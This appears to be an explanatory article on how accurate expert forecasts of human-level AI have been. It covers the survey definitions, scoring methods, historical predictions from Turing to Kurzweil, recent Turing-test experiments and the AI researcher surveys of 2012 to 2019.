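# Expert forecasts of human-level AI: how accurate they have been, and the step to superintelligence

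## What the forecasts predict and how their accuracy is measured

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do the full range of things people can do, not just one activity such as chess or translation. Since 1950, researchers, professional forecasters and company leaders have predicted when it will arrive. Some named a year in a lecture or a book, while others answered surveys, traded on prediction markets or built models that project the growth of computing power. Their dates differ by as much as a century.

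Most of these forecasts can't be marked right or wrong yet, because the date has not passed and the event has not occurred. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They concluded that nobody has a track record of predicting when human-level AI will arrive, because it happens only once and had not happened yet. Anyone judging the forecasts' accuracy therefore has to rely on partial evidence, and first has to establish what each forecaster was predicting.

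### Four definitions

The main surveys use four definitions of human-level AI. The oldest comes from a poll of four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Müller and Bostrom coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) because they wanted a standard based on what a machine can do and a name not already tied to a school of thought.

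AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, kept the name but changed what it referred to. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the group's first survey of AI researchers, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported its third. In each survey, the team asked a separate set of respondents a parallel question about the full automation of labour.

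The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the newest definition, which is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a label close to human-level AI. The definition is from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-term geopolitical questions).

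| Target | Core wording | Work covered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2012-13 survey | "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" | Most professions | No condition |
| HLMI, AI Impacts surveys | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | Every task | Below human cost |
| Full automation of labour, AI Impacts surveys | "when all occupations are fully automatable", by machines that are better and cheaper than workers | Every occupation | Below human cost |
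| AGI, Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | outperforms "the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation" | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each such occupation | Up to five times human cost |

The 2012-13 definition is the loosest of the four. A machine could meet it while failing at many professions, however much it cost to run. The definition is also vague. One expert replied that he or she could not say what a "typical human" is, and Müller and Bostrom later regretted leaving "most" unexplained. "Most" might refer to most entries in a list of professions, or to the professions that most working people have. A machine that could drive, sell and clean might meet the definition only on the second reading.

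Grace and colleagues based their 2016 definition on this one but deliberately made it more demanding by requiring machines to be better than people at everything, for less money. To make it somewhat less strict, they told respondents to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. HLMI would still have arrived if machines could do every job but employers kept hiring people.

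As defined, HLMI and full automation of labour should arrive at about the same time. An occupation is either one complicated task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat workers at every task should already beat them at every occupation. HLMI is, if anything, the stricter target, because some tasks belong to no occupation.

Respondents answered the other way round. In all three AI Impacts surveys the people who had the question about occupations gave a 50% date more than sixty years later than the people who had the question about tasks (2116 against 2047 in the survey of 2023). Grace and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they did not know why, and offered some candidates:

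- Only the HLMI question came with the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- Respondents on the occupations branch first had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking through real jobs may have made them more cautious.
- Some may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".
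- Some may have slipped from feasibility into adoption, in spite of the instruction.

A former AI Impacts employee suspects, in the LessWrong post *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, that the gap between the two dates arises mainly because people imagine a "task" as short and well specified, while a job also includes vague responsibilities. That seems plausible, but none of the explanations easily accounts for a gap of seventy years. The gap is a reason to distrust either date on its own, and most reports of these surveys give only the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

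The panel's AGI definition is easier to meet than the other two in some ways and harder in others. Compared with the AI Impacts definition of HLMI, it is easier in that it leaves out physical work, allows failure at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation and lets a system cost five times as much as a person. It is harder in that it sets the human standard at the 90th percentile and requires a commercially available system, whereas HLMI need only be feasible. A system that did all office work superbly but could not do manual work might meet the panel's definition and still fall short of the "most human professions" in the 2012-13 definition. The panel also fixes the human standard at 2025 performance, so the bar does not rise if AI helps people get better at their jobs.

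Readers, including specialists, easily confuse these targets. For example, Sarma and colleagues quote the 2012-13 wording of HLMI when describing a gap that the AI Impacts team found using different wording. Whether the systems of late 2026 count as human-level also depends on the definition. Superintelligence goes beyond all four targets and means AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually every cognitive domain.

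### Probabilities, median dates and scores

A full forecast of this kind is a probability distribution over years. For every year *t*, the forecaster gives a probability, *F(t)*, that the event will have happened by then. *F(t)* never falls as *t* increases, but it need not reach 100%, because the forecaster may think the event might never happen.

Survey teams find points on this curve in two ways. They can fix the probability and ask for the year ("by when do you see a 50% chance?"), or fix the year and ask for the probability ("how likely is it within 20 years?"). The fixed-year question produces later dates, even though the two are logically equivalent. In 2023 the 50% point for HLMI was 34 years away for people asked the fixed-year question and 17 years away for people asked the fixed-probability question. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal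 weight. They fitted a smooth curve to three points from each respondent, then averaged the curves.

The median date is the year at which *F* reaches 50%. Most headlines report this date, but it doesn't show how widely the forecast is spread. On the averaged curve for HLMI in the 2023 survey, the probability reached 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, therefore advises people to quote two points on the curve instead of a single year. He reanalysed the same survey, pooling the answers about tasks and occupations and taking the median across respondents where the survey team had taken the mean. His combined curve gives 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103, which puts the median date 26 years later using the same survey answers. Individual experts also differed widely, with the middle half giving probabilities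 from 1% to 60% for 2048.

Surveys also differ in how they calculate the median. Müller and Bostrom took the middle of the years their respondents gave for a 50% chance, which was 2040. The mean of the same answers was 2081, because respondents could choose a year as late as 5000 but none before 2012. AI Impacts instead uses the year when its averaged curve reaches 50%. The 2012-13 medians and the AI Impacts medians therefore differ in the people surveyed, the definition used and the method of calculation.

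The expert panel's median date is conditional. Panellists first gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then the year they expected this if it happened at all. The median answers were 80% and 2050. A person who held both views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). Based on the panel's other figures, that person's unconditional median date would fall in the later 2050s.

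Probabilities have to be scored differently from yes-or-no predictions. One standard is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Measuring calibration requires many resolved questions. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being informative. If half the questions in a set turn out "yes", someone who answers 50% to every one is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which events are more likely.

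The Brier score, which dates from 1950, also reflects how far a forecaster manages to separate the events that happen from those that do not. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an automated forecasting system, gives the usual formula:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *n* is the number of questions, *p* is the probability the forecaster gave an event, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who is certain and right every time scores 0, one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and one who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

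A forecaster who exaggerates should expect a worse Brier score. If the forecaster believes an event has probability *q* and states probability *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*. Scores are comparable only between people who answered the same questions, since anyone can do well on easy ones.

### What an open forecast can show

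Suppose forecaster A gave human-level AI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, forecaster B gave it 3%, and it does not arrive by then. That outcome favours B only slightly, because both forecasters thought it likely: A gave it an 80% chance and B gave it 97%. The strength of the evidence for B is the ratio of those probabilities, 0.97/0.80, or about 1.2 to 1. An observer who had trusted the two equally would now put B ahead by 55% to 45%.

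It would take about sixteen independent results of this size to build up odds of 20 to 1. Human-level AI arrives once, so the sixteen results do not exist. (A string of empty years does not supply them either, because the forecasts for neighbouring years stand or fall together.)

If the event had happened, it would have been much stronger evidence, favouring A's forecast of 20% over B's 3% by nearly 7 to 1 (0.20/0.03). Years without the event are weak evidence, except against people who were confident it would come early. Someone who gave a 95% chance of it happening by 2026 would have left only 5% for it not happening, so the evidence would favour B over that person by about 19 to 1.

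In the 2012-13 survey, the median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022. It did not arrive by then, but this counts very little against the forecast, which gave that outcome a 90% chance. HLMI's absence also does not show whether a forecaster whose median date is 2050 is more accurate than one whose median date is 2100, if both gave the same small probability to the years so far.

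### Indirect tests

Forecasts that are still unresolved provide little evidence about accuracy. Most of the evidence comes from forecasts whose dates have passed, forecasts of narrower milestones that have since resolved, and changes in a group's forecasts when it is asked again.

Of these, only expired dates concern human-level AI itself. They give a lopsided record because they can expose predictions that were too early, such as 1990, but never those that were too late, and a date such as 2090 can't yet be tested. The people in the record are also not a fair sample. According to AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), optimists are more likely to become experts in the field, and predictions of near dates are more likely to reach the public record. The group guessed that optimism brought the median prediction forward by around two decades, and that the habit of volunteering near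 dates brought it forward by less than one decade.

People who predicted human-level AI often had different events in mind. When an interviewer asked several AI researchers about machines roughly as good as humans, Pei Wang took this to mean a machine that processes information on the same principles as a person, while Nils Nilsson took it to mean machines that could do about 80% of human jobs.

Milestones are narrower achievements that forecasters predict dates for alongside human-level AI, such as a high score on a named test or a song that listeners cannot tell from a hit. Forecasts of milestones can be scored for accuracy because there are many milestones and they resolve within a few years. For example, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that most had predicted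 slower progress than occurred.

Forecasters who predict milestones well may not predict the date of HLMI well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and found that the two groups predicted the year's progress about equally well. The people with later dates did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two forecasters can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when HLMI will arrive, because they disagree about what those scores mean for work in general. Sarma and colleagues have a similar worry, that no data show whether the judgement of superforecasters or AI researchers should weigh more. Superforecasters earned their reputation on short, well-specified questions, while AI researchers know the technology but have no special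 training in prediction.

Some milestones are also hard to judge. AI Impacts counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year, whether or not it chooses to. A public demonstration shows that a task is feasible, but a task may be feasible even if no one has demonstrated it.

Revisions are informative because a forecaster who uses all the available evidence cannot know which way her next revision will go. If she expects to think the event more likely next year, she should think it more likely now. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that the earlier forecasts were wrong in the opposite direction. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median forecast for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, so nearly all of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

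That series surveyed different pools of people. Its 2022 respondents had published at two conferences and its 2023 respondents at six conferences and journals, although Grace and colleagues found that the wider pool made no notable difference. The expert panel offers a cleaner comparison because the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same 264 experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a scale that ends at 10, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

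Even then, a revision shows only that forecasters have changed their minds. Those who read the same news tend to revise in the same direction, which can be the wrong one. Members of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, have moved their dates both later and earlier within about a year. In late 2025 its best-known member, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his date for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave earlier dates than before for a narrower event, an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them, including Kokotajlo, now expect it in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows the work down. Both revisions may have been reasonable given the news at the time, but only the outcome can show whether the new dates are more accurate.

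## Predictions by individuals, 1950 to 2011

For most of this period nobody polled AI researchers regularly, so the record consists mainly of forecasts by individuals who named a year in a paper, book or interview. The table lists six of the best-known. The wording of those from 1958 to 1988 comes from The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an unsigned website. It collects failed forecasts, so it isn't evidence of how typical they were.

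| Forecaster | Year | Claim | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing | 1950 | Machines will fool an average interrogator about 30% of the time in five minutes of typed conversation | About 2000 | About 25 years late |
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | 1958 | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | 1968 | 1997 |
| Herbert Simon | 1965 | By 1985 machines will be able to do "any work a man can do" | 1985 | Did not happen |
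| Marvin Minsky (disputed) | 1970 | "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years | 1978 at the latest | Did not happen |
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | "computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010" | About 2010 | Did not happen |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2002 | A computer will pass the Turing test | 2029 | Open |

Simon's 1965 claim and those of Minsky and Moravec are about human-level AI itself. Simon's sets the highest bar of the three, since "any work" is close to the "every task" of the later surveys, though it lacks their condition on cost. The chess forecast was about a milestone, which IBM's Deep Blue reached 29 years after the deadline by beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue could only play chess, so reaching the milestone did not bring general ability.

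The Minsky quotation is the least reliable. It comes from a journalist's article in *Life* magazine, and Minsky reportedly said later that the journalist had misquoted him. But there is other evidence against Minsky as a forecaster. According to the same archive, he wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which is also wrong if a generation is thirty years.

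None of the six forecasts included a probability, so nobody can calculate Brier scores for them. I. J. Good came closer to giving a probability in 1965, when he thought a machine more intelligent than any person was "more probable than not" before 2000. Simon gave no number, but his wording expressed certainty, and a forecast that confident scores very badly if the event has not happened by its date.

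### Turing's forecast and the 2025 test

In Turing's imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, then tries to tell which is the person. Turing expected that by about 2000 an average interrogator would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. He meant this as a forecast, though later writers have often used it as a pass mark. But in a BBC radio discussion in 1952, he said he thought it would take at least a hundred years for a machine to do well if the interrogator could ask anything.

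In 2000 no program could pass as a person in open conversation, and chatbots relied largely on scripted replies. Early large language models also did poorly when interrogators could compare them directly with a person. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) describes one such test, with no time limit, in which interrogators identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine 97% of the time.

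The result changed with an experiment first released in 2025. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes its final form. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 paid online participants. In each game, one participant, the interrogator, had up to five minutes to talk to another participant and an AI system on a split screen. Conversations typically lasted only eight messages. Jones and Bergen told every language model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it some background facts. In some games they added the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. A system's win rate is the share of games in which interrogators chose it as the human.

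| System | Undergraduates | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen used a stricter standard than Turing's 30%. They counted a system as passing if interrogators did no better than chance, taking it for the human about 50% of the time or more. Both models passed with the persona, and interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human much more often than they chose the actual person. Without the persona, neither model passed reliably, but both exceeded 30% overall. Turing's figure is an easy standard when the interrogators are casual, since even ELIZA nearly reached it among the online participants.

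Rahimov and colleagues objected to the design because games were short, participants switched between the roles of interrogator and witness, and nobody earned a bonus for a correct answer. They also argued that a perfect imitation should win half the time, so a rate above 50% is a sign of a flaw in the experiment. Jones and Bergen replied that people differ in how human they seem to strangers, and a machine can seem more human than the average person.

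Rahimov and colleagues ran their own, stricter test, in which they paid a bonus for correct answers and gave each participant one role. Interrogators correctly identified the machine in 22 of 31 games (71%) when it had a humanlike persona, and in 27 of 29 when it did not. The machine was Llama 3.2 1B, a model small enough to run on a phone, so we can infer little about leading systems from this result. But even this small model, with the persona, did almost exactly as well as Turing had forecast.

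The objection about length is now much weaker. Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games in which every conversation lasted the full 15 minutes. GPT-5, which replaced the discontinued GPT-4.5, won 59% of its games and Llama won 56%, while ELIZA's win rate fell to 17%.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, set no time limit for their games, which were in Finnish and took 30 to 100 minutes. The researchers expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail, because Finnish is scarce in training data and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. Of the 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 chose the model and 3 were undecided. Many judges took colloquial language as a sign of a person, which misled them more often than it helped. The sample is small, so the result is compatible with judges being able to spot the model up to two-thirds of the time.

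The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that the models did well only because researchers had coached them to play a slangy introvert, and that ELIZA beat an uncoached ChatGPT. The margin was 23% to 21%, too small to count as a win. The Finnish experiment also bears on his complaint, because Segersven and Henttonen did not write a persona themselves. They gave the model the instructions that human players received and had it write its own prompt, adding only a rule about the length of answers.

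Marcus mainly objects that the test measures human gullibility, not intelligence. Jones and Bergen partly agree, concluding that it measures how humanlike a system seems. Interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and a witness's ignorance was one of the better clues that the witness was human. In a *Science* passage quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Model Fools People Into Thinking It’s Human 73% of Exchanges*, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell says that fluent language, like chess, is not conclusive proof of general intelligence.

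That dispute affects what the result means, but not how to score Turing's forecast. He predicted how well machines would do in the game, and they reached that level about 25 years later than he expected. All four survey definitions of human-level AI concern work, and five minutes of small talk is little evidence of whether a machine can do it.

### Kurzweil's 2029 and the bet with Kapor

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who worked on speech and text recognition, has long predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet against him. Under the terms given in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), the Long Now Foundation administers the bet and the proceeds go to a charity the winner chooses. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) gives the stake as $20,000. It appeared after the makers of Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old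 boy from Ukraine, announced that it had passed the test. Kurzweil was unimpressed by the chatbot and said he expected a long period of dubious claims.

The bet is still open. The San Diego results don't settle it, because the rules require each judge to interview each candidate for two hours, far longer than the games there lasted. In Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, 525 forecasters put the chance that an AI passes the bet's test in time at 85%.

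If they are right, Kurzweil will have predicted a date nearly correctly from 27 years away, which nobody else in the table did. His reasons have held up less well. He argued that scientists would reverse-engineer the human brain, making it possible to build programs that think like people, but the systems that now pass shorter versions of the test came from training on text. His other premise, that computing power would keep growing exponentially, has held up much better.

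Kurzweil also made many shorter-range forecasts, which allow a partial check. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) split the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements. Nine volunteers made 531 assessments, counting a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. They rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest. Armstrong and colleagues thought this impressive for such specific statements. They were less impressed by Kurzweil's judgement of his own record, since reviews he commissioned scored him at 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. They advised readers to trust his trend lines more than his judgement.

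### Whether the optimists spoke for their field

Simon, Newell and Minsky were leading figures in AI, so their dates could be taken as the expert opinion of the time. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, which gave the field its name, was also optimistic. Its four organisers, including Minsky, thought that ten men working for two months could make "a significant advance" on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language or form concepts. Armstrong and colleagues judge that this would have looked like the most reliable forecast available in 1955, because some of the organisers had built working computers and they had divided the problem into sensible parts. They went wrong in assuming that tasks people find easy, such as understanding a sentence, would be easy to program.

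The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had no such credentials. *Alchemy and AI*, his 1965 paper for RAND, described a pattern in which early success led to lofty claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment, and predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade too. Dreyfus argued that computers would struggle with ambiguous language and context, and that good chess programs were a long way off. He was right about all of this for decades. But he also suggested that digital computers were near the limit of what they could do, and that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines with them. He was wrong about that, since Deep Blue and the language models are digital programs.

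Dreyfus was an outsider, so his scepticism is weak evidence of opinion within the field. A poll by the British AI researcher Donald Michie is better evidence. In 1973 he published the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence, about ten times the number of people known to have made public predictions before 1980. Most were far more cautious than Simon or Minsky and put human-level AI 50 or more years away, in 2023 or later.

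The majority in Michie's poll also did better. An open-ended answer such as "more than 50 years" is easier to get right than a single year, but anyone who believed it in 1973 would not have expected human-level AI by 1985 or 2000.

By the early 1970s, the famous optimists probably did not represent their field. Armstrong and colleagues mention the poll as one piece of evidence that experts who publish predictions differ from their colleagues. The poll can't show what researchers thought in 1958 or 1965, before the first disappointments, when the field was so small that Simon, Newell and Minsky made up a good part of it.

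### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

The fullest study of individual forecasts is by Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with advanced AI, had searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 included a date. Armstrong reduced each of them to one year for the arrival of human-level AI, using these rules:

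- For a range of years he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- If the forecaster had named a year with a 50% chance, he used that year.
- For a collection of expert opinions he took the median expert's date.
- If the forecaster had dated only a weaker AI or a superintelligent one, he used that date unchanged.

Phrases such as "within thirty years" could mean a range or an end date, so he used the context to decide which. He also classified each forecaster as an expert (someone with a background in AI, software or a related field) or a non-expert (such as a journalist or an amateur). Experts made 62 predictions and non-experts made 33.

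The predicted dates varied widely. Experts often differed by fifty years, and in the later paper, Armstrong and colleagues reported a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts, excluding predictions beyond 2100. The two groups also expected human-level AI after similar lengths of time. Twenty-one expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%) were for 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala describe this cluster as 15 to 25 years. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

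Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, and the theory failed. Of the 55 forecasters whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 (22%) had named a date within five years of their expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala had expected the experts to do badly. Psychologists who study expertise find that experts judge well when a task repeats and feedback comes quickly, and neither is true of predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Many forecasters also based their dates on when computing power would reach some estimate of the brain's capacity. Armstrong and Sotala accept that this kind of progress, which they call "grind", is fairly predictable. But the date follows only if AI needs no new ideas, and forecasters often left out that part of the argument.

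The cluster is often quoted as proof that AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala were more careful, calling it "weak evidence" that experts prefer such dates. It could also arise without any bias. Someone who thinks that human-level AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year will always put the median date 20 years ahead. That person would have to believe that decades of research had brought the goal no closer, which is an odd view for an AI researcher but not an absurd one. (In later surveys of AI researchers the distance shrank.)

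The resemblance to failed predictions is weak evidence too, since only forecasts with fairly near dates could have failed by 2012.

### What the critics found

The most basic problem is selection bias. Most of the database's entries are statements that people chose to make in public, which lean towards early dates for the reasons AI Impacts gave. Researchers who thought the question premature are largely missing, so the cluster may describe only those who volunteer predictions.

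Under Armstrong's rule for collections of opinions, all 67 respondents to Michie's poll became one entry, with the same weight as one journalist's guess. The database holds few other predictions from before 1980, so if each respondent had counted separately, cautious dates would have dominated the period that now seems the most over-optimistic.

The analysis also contained errors, and by 2015 AI Impacts considered the finding that experts resemble non-experts to be "in doubt" because of them. AI Impacts staff and the researcher Paul Christiano went through the data again and removed duplicates and entries from sources that seemed likely to have recorded only early predictions. They also removed Michie's poll, leaving only public statements. This made the data more consistent but removed the main evidence on what the majority who made no public predictions thought.

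Even if the finding about experts holds, AI Impacts considers it only weak evidence against their expertise, because laypeople may be repeating dates they heard from experts. It found that, apart from the very oldest, earlier predictions were spread in much the same way as recent ones, which weakly suggests that forecasters were not responding much to new evidence. It also found some sign that predictions clustered around 20 years ahead, but little evidence that bias was the cause. AI Impacts thinks the predictions may still be informative as a whole, even though some are a century apart and most are wrong by decades.

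## Surveys of AI researchers from 2012 to 2019, and how their milestone forecasts turned out

Surveys avoid the main weakness of collected predictions, because the organisers choose whom to ask and so hear from researchers who would never have announced a date. Five surveys between 2012 and 2019 asked researchers about human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom ran the earliest, and Grace and colleagues ran one for AI Impacts in 2016. Walsh put Müller and Bostrom's question to a larger group in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked people at three conferences how much paid human work AI would be able to do. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported a survey from late 2019 that repeated much of the 2016 one.

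| Survey | When | Who answered | Response rate | Target | Year of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012-13 | 170 people from four groups | 31% | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | 352 authors from two machine-learning conferences | 21% | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| Walsh | 2017 | 200 AI researchers, 101 roboticists, 548 non-experts | Not reported | Same as Müller and Bostrom | 2061, 2065 and 2039 |
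| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | 164 people at three AI conferences | 40% | 90% or 99% of paid tasks, as well as a typical human | 2043 or 2068 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 296 authors from the same two conferences as in 2016 | 20% | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid worker | 2060 |

### Who answered

Müller and Bostrom's overall date of 2040 combines four groups that differed in outlook and in their willingness to reply.

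| Group | Replies | Year of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| People at two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 |

The first group, people committed to building general AI, were the most willing to reply, gave the earliest date and made up 42% of the sample. Müller and Bostrom also excluded anyone who answered "never" from the medians. Only 4% gave that answer when asked for the year by which human-level AI would be 50% likely, but 16% did when asked for the 90% year, so the published 90% median of 2075 is somewhat too early as a summary of all the respondents' views.

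Walsh objected that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI researchers, and suspected that people outside the general-AI community would be more cautious. His results fit that suspicion, since the AI researchers in his survey gave a date 21 years later for the same definition. But the make-up of the sample explains only part of the difference, because the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey said 2050, which is still eleven years earlier than Walsh's researchers. Walsh's dates of 2061 and 2065 are also less exact than they look, because they are interpolated from a short list of answer options with nothing between 2050 and 2075.

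Walsh's non-experts were readers of an online article about a program that had beaten leading poker players. Their median forecast was 2039. Walsh concluded that the public expected too much too soon, but the gap between their forecast and the experts' doesn't by itself show which group was wrong.

Who is surveyed can matter even more. In 2006, at a conference at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary, the organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and another 41% said machines never would.

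The 2016 survey is more likely to be representative of its field, because the team wrote to every author at two leading machine-learning conferences instead of picking experts. The invitation didn't mention the subject, which made it harder for people with strong views to select themselves. Respondents had fewer citations and fewer years in the field than non-respondents, but neither predicted when a person expected HLMI. Grace and colleagues found that forecasts did vary with where people had studied as undergraduates. Those who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Nothing about the technology explains this 44-year difference between people who publish at the same conferences.

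Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked what percentage of humans' paid tasks AI could do, and avoided terms such as "general intelligence". Their respondents thought AI could do 21.5% of these tasks in 2018, and expected 40% by 2023 and 60% by 2028. They gave a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of them within 25 years if many specialised systems shared the work, and within about 33 years if a single broadly capable system had to do it. Here, too, people at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than the other respondents, and were more certain of them.

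### Why the 2016 median has several dates

Writers quote the HLMI median from the 2016 survey as anywhere from 2056 to 2062, though all the figures come from the same set of answers.

| Date | What it is |
|---|---|
| 2056 | The median answer, 40 years, from people who had to name a year, counted from 2016 |
| 2057 | The same median as AI Impacts quotes it, apparently counted from 2017, when the results came out |
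| 2058 | A re-analysis by Zhang and colleagues with a different way of averaging |
| 2061 | The main published result, 45 years, from the average of all respondents' curves |
| 2062 | The figure for just the 49 people who answered again in 2019 |

The difference between 2058 and 2061 comes from two ways of combining the respondents' curves. Each curve was a gamma distribution, defined by a shape parameter and a scale parameter. Grace and colleagues averaged the curves year by year. Zhang and colleagues took the median of each parameter and drew one curve from the two medians, which gives less weight to extreme answers.

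None of these dates is a mistake, and six years is a small range for a forecast this uncertain. The forecast changed far more when the survey team changed the question.

### How much the wording mattered

The largest effect was the gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations. In 2016 the averaged curve for full automation of labour reached 50% in 2138, 122 years away, compared with 2061 for HLMI. In the unprocessed answers, reported in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance within 20 years, while the median respondent to the question about occupations gave full automation a 0.01% chance. Respondents also expected the job of AI researcher to be automated in 50 years, although others in the same survey expected machines to be better than people at every task in 40.

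A second effect came from asking for a probability instead of a year. People asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing said in 40 years, but those asked for its probability within 40 years said 30%. The gap was wider for some milestones, such as a robot folding laundry as well as a shop worker. People asked for years gave this a 50% chance within five and a half years and a 90% chance within ten, while those asked for probabilities gave it a 55% chance within ten. The effect doesn't always run in the same direction, though. Across ten milestones that were checked, asking for probabilities produced later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier for two.

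Respondents were thus very sensitive to differences that should hardly matter, yet they seem to have largely ignored how human-level AI was defined. AI researchers gave 2061 both in Walsh's survey, which used the loose 2012-13 definition, and in the 2016 AI Impacts survey, which used a far stricter one. Zhang and colleagues' definition was also easier to meet than the AI Impacts one, since it let machines fail at almost a tenth of tasks, but their respondents gave 2060. The samples and methods differ, so the match could be partly chance. But if respondents had thought through what each definition required, the easier ones should have produced noticeably earlier dates.

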